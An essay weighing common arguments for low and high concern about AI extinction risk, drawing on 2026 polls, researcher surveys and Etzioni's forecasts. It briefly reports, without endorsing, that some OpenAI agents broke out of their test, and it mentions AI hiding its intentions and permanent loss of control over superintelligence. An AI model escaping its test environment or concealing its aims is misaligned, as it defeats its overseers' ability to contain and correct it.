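Most Americans say they are worried about AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on September 30, 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Only 11 percent were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported earlier that month that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

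Both polls came soon after alarming news. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Some of the worry recorded in the polls may fade as coverage of these events declines.

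YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent now, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups saw the same technical progress, so progress alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Political loyalty may have affected liberals, conservatives or both, but we can't tell from these figures whose level of concern is more reasonable.

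Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI, which leaves about 2 percent who thought it likely and did. So roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with roughly 5 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to people's priorities.

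This looks like a large unexplained discount, and some of it probably is. But Jain mentions no date in the question, so some respondents may have been thinking of a distant century. Voters may also have little reason to choose a candidate based on AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an October poll in which few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, though about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. So "don't care" is too strong a description of voters who leave AI out of their top two issues.

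### Why naming another worry first is not dismissal

AI researchers also tend to name other worries first. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses and sorted the answers to an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk, while 10.6 percent mentioned malicious use, 9.9 percent misuse and 8.8 percent misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues consider this a corrective to the focus on speculative, long-term risks and want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public.

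The result is good evidence that extinction is not most AI researchers' biggest worry about AI. It doesn't show how many dismiss the risk, because respondents could name only one worry. A researcher whose fear of misuse is 8 out of 10 and of extinction 7 would give the same answer as one who worries most about misuse and finds extinction absurd. Only 1.4 percent of respondents answered that nothing about AI worried them.

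The figure also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues grouped the answers. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0 percent) and about humans losing their power (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. The three total 8.4 percent, almost level with misinformation, or less if some answers fall in more than one category. Researchers' worries also matched their beliefs, as coherence requires. Of those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

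The survey is also limited because only 7.6 percent of the people invited responded, and they did so in June and July 2024, before much of the progress that caused the alarm of 2026.

Quinnipiac's poll shows that people can worry about human survival and still worry more about something else. Asked which concerned them more, 52 percent of Americans chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Since 73 percent were concerned about human survival, at least 40 percent were concerned about it but did not choose autonomous agents as the greater worry.

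Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, sides with the majority in fearing people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than AI itself. That ranking is reasonable, but the title continues "and you shouldn't be either". Both dangers can be serious even if one is larger, so this further claim needs a separate argument that the danger from AI itself is small.

### "My rent worries me more"

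This is the easiest of the common reasons to defend. Rent is due on a known date, the tenant can do something about it, and worrying helps them remember to pay. Worrying about AI all month would probably change nothing. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern about AI is that it will take jobs, including his own. He would have to deal with losing his job himself, but he has almost no influence over whether AI stays under control.

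The same reasoning applies to other hazards. A tenant who worries more about rent than about AI would presumably also worry more about rent than about asteroids or nuclear war. If they came to believe that an AI catastrophe was likely next year, we should expect them to worry more about AI, even though they would still have to pay rent.

The tenant can be excused for giving AI risk little attention or money, being short of both. That defence doesn't justify opposing a safety rule that would cost them almost nothing, and few people use it that way. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A minister responsible for technology can't use the tenant's defence, because dealing with such risks is part of the job.

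### "It is too far off", in 2016 and in 2026

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, made a careful version of this argument in September 2016. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the main American association of AI researchers sent one question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf, asking when "we will achieve Superintelligence". Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent chose more than 25 years, and 25 percent chose never. Etzioni called anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

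In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell, a prominent AI researcher, had answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. They pointed to a survey in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who responded saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would on balance be bad or catastrophic for humanity. They added that by Etzioni's logic, people should ignore catastrophic climate change if it was more than 25 years away.

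The climate comparison shows that the date alone can't support the conclusion. Etzioni's best defence would have been that climate scientists already knew what caused warming and how to reduce it, whereas nobody in 2016 knew what a superintelligent system would look like. This defence is about whether early work is useful, and many AI researchers seem to have agreed with it. In a survey described on Slate Star Codex, 63 percent rated working on the problem at that time as less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Scott Alexander's charitable reading was that they found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet.

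A rough calculation also supports giving the problem low priority in 2016. If we treat Etzioni's 7.5 percent as the chance of superintelligence within 25 years, and 15 percent as the chance that it would go badly, the combined chance is about 1 percent. The share of experts who choose an answer is not really a probability, and "badly" includes outcomes far short of extinction. Still, a person with these beliefs could reasonably leave most of the work for later, but could not say there was no threat, especially as "more than 25 years" covers both 2042 and the distant future. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quoted one respondent who thought superintelligence would most likely take centuries.

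In 2020 Etzioni did what few sceptics do and named the evidence that would change his mind. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his article, which listed four "canaries", or early signs that human-level AI was coming:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- AI doctors that can handle much more than medical images
- an AI assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

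Etzioni does well on the evidence test, and the list implies that he would be more concerned if the date moved closer. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also infers that he would side with those who are alarmed if he expected human-level AI much sooner.

The weak point was his claim that there would be "ample time" to prepare after a canary collapsed. He didn't estimate how long preparation would take, and he expected it to consist of designing off-switches and identifying limits AI must not cross. The LessWrong reply objected that his canaries were supposed to show that human-level AI was close, so work that takes many years would have to start before they collapsed.

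By late 2026 the conversation canary has clearly collapsed. In 2020 Etzioni asked Amazon's Alexa what to do about a trophy that was too large for his carry-on bag, and it had no answer. Any leading chatbot can now help with the trophy and then discuss the history of air travel. The other canaries are harder to judge. AI agents complete many research tasks, but OpenAI said in September that its staff still set the priorities. Anyone who adopted Etzioni's list in 2020 should be more concerned now. Someone who names a new canary every time one collapses has stopped testing their view.

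AGI forecasts have also shortened. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports the AI policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that people once expected AGI in many decades and now mostly expect it in the next few to 20 years. That is within the 25-year horizon Etzioni used in 2016. Someone who says "too far off" today has to believe that most of these forecasts are wrong or that 20 years is too far ahead to think about, which is hard to defend because people who pay into a pension already plan that far ahead.

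Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* defends the first position well. It argues, against the consensus in the industry, that AI firms are not very close to building a system that could threaten humanity, and that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. AI companies have a financial motive to say that powerful systems are coming soon. Obsolete reports that most of the worried experts interviewed had moved their own predicted dates slightly later over the previous year.

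But Brookings accepts that people will have to face existential risk before they build generally intelligent systems, so somebody has to keep checking how close those systems are. A sceptic should also allow for being wrong. If a sceptic thinks AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving within a decade, and a one in ten chance of then causing a catastrophe, the risk is 1 percent. In Jones's main calculation, a 1 percent risk of extinction justified heavy spending, provided it worked about as well as he assumed.

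In 2016 "too far off" was a fair reason to give most research on AI catastrophe a low priority, though a poor reason to deny the threat. In late 2026 it is a fair reason only for someone whose forecast is well outside the usual range and who has a clear idea of what would change it. People who have repeated the phrase for ten years without revising anything fail the date test. Experts in Field's survey who agreed with the phrase also tended to think that people could control AI whenever it came. That belief may have been the actual reason for many of them, in which case they should give it instead.

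Etzioni (2026), in *Etzioni on AI*, describes a debate with the physicist Max Tegmark in which the main disagreement had shifted from a date to whether the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test that summer had gone rogue or people had made a mistake. Neither trusted companies to regulate themselves, and both wanted each AI system to have access only to what its work requires.

### "Someone will solve it"

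Most people can't inspect a bridge, and they drive over it because they trust engineers to have done so. Relying on specialists is a sensible use of limited time, and a citizen can rely on AI safety researchers in the same way. But engineers have built many safe bridges, while nobody has yet kept a superintelligent system under control.

The citizen can at least name some of the people responsible. Hubinger's team at Anthropic works on this problem, but he says the company still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, has said publicly that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. The specialists may still succeed, but people who feel reassured by their work should take these warnings into account.

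Many Americans would also have trouble naming the AI companies as the ones who will solve the problem, since 74 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. Someone who distrusts them and still expects a solution needs another group in mind, such as government scientists or universities, and some reason to think that group has enough money and access.

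When a private citizen says that someone will solve the problem, the statement is acceptable as a hope but weak as a forecast. The citizen can make it more reasonable with little effort by supporting the rules and research that a solution would need. A government or an AI company that says the same thing deserves much harsher criticism, because it is one of the few bodies that could solve the problem.

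### "Nobody knows, so I ignore it"

The first half of this statement is nearly true. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The two may not mean the same thing by "doom", which some people use for extinction and others for the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society.

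Not knowing whether a danger will occur doesn't justify ignoring it. Most homeowners insure their houses without knowing whether they will burn down. To ignore a danger is to act as if its probability were close to zero, which is itself a confident estimate. Even someone who is 99 percent sure that the chance is 0.1 percent, but allows a 1 percent chance that an expert who says 10 percent is right, should act on about 0.2 percent, double the lower figure.

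The best defence of complacency about AI is in Etzioni's 2020 article, where he compared planning for very unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the cost of being wrong would be infinite. If an enormous loss could make up for any lack of evidence, people would have to prepare for every disaster that anyone invented, and a person may fairly refuse to do that. But this defence covers only tiny probabilities that no evidence supports, so it doesn't justify dismissing an AI researcher's estimate of 10 percent, even if that estimate is rough.

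Another defence is that nobody knows which actions would help, and some could make matters worse. That can justify doing nothing for now, particularly for someone with little influence. But it is also a reason to find out more, which a person who ignores the subject will not do. They could not pass the evidence test, because they have decided not to read the news where any evidence that should change their mind would appear. Of these four reasons for low concern, this is the clearest mistake in reasoning, although a busy person who makes it may do no harm.

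### The same tests for alarm

High concern about AI proves no more than low concern does, so alarmed people should face the same questions. Hubinger's estimate should fall sharply if he came to expect superintelligence only in 2060, because it covers the next decade. Other people's alarm depends less on the date. Dafoe and Russell, for example, denied in 2016 that they or Bostrom had ever called superintelligence imminent. Small changes in forecasts should also make little difference to concern. Under Sozou's formula with k at 0.05, moving a danger from 10 years away to 12 lowers its weight from 0.67 to 0.63. The worried experts interviewed for Obsolete could therefore move their dates slightly later and stay almost as worried without inconsistency.

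Complacent people can count the same doubt twice, and alarmed people can make the same mistake with evidence. Axios lists estimates of 10 to 20 percent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20 percent from Elon Musk, and over 10 percent from Hubinger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly". These people have read much of the same research and heard each other's arguments. Suppose a reader starts at 5 percent and thinks one such warning is twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. That warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 10 percent. Treating all four as independent and equally strong would raise it to about 46 percent.

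Comparisons with other hazards can also expose weak arguments for alarm. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. The comparison is fair in one respect, since people should not accept a risk from AI companies that they would refuse from an aircraft maker. But engineers can base estimates for aircraft on millions of flights, while a 10 percent estimate for AI may, as Axios notes, be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Anyone who thinks a small chance of extinction justifies stopping AI should also be willing to apply that rule to dangerous research on viruses.

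People who are sure that nobody will solve the alignment problem need to explain why the researchers working on it will fail. Christiano's warning does better on this point because it applies only if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. Good evidence that researchers had achieved such alignment should reduce his alarm.

Some forms of alarm leave no room for such evidence. If someone treats an AI's misbehavior as a sign that AI is dangerous, and its good behavior only as a sign that it is hiding its intentions, then nothing the AI does can reassure them. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent has a similar problem. To reach even odds, he would need evidence about 10,000 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is not. Few people have evidence that strong about anything decades ahead, and someone who puts the risk at 0.01 percent would need equally strong evidence that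 AI is dangerous to reach even odds.
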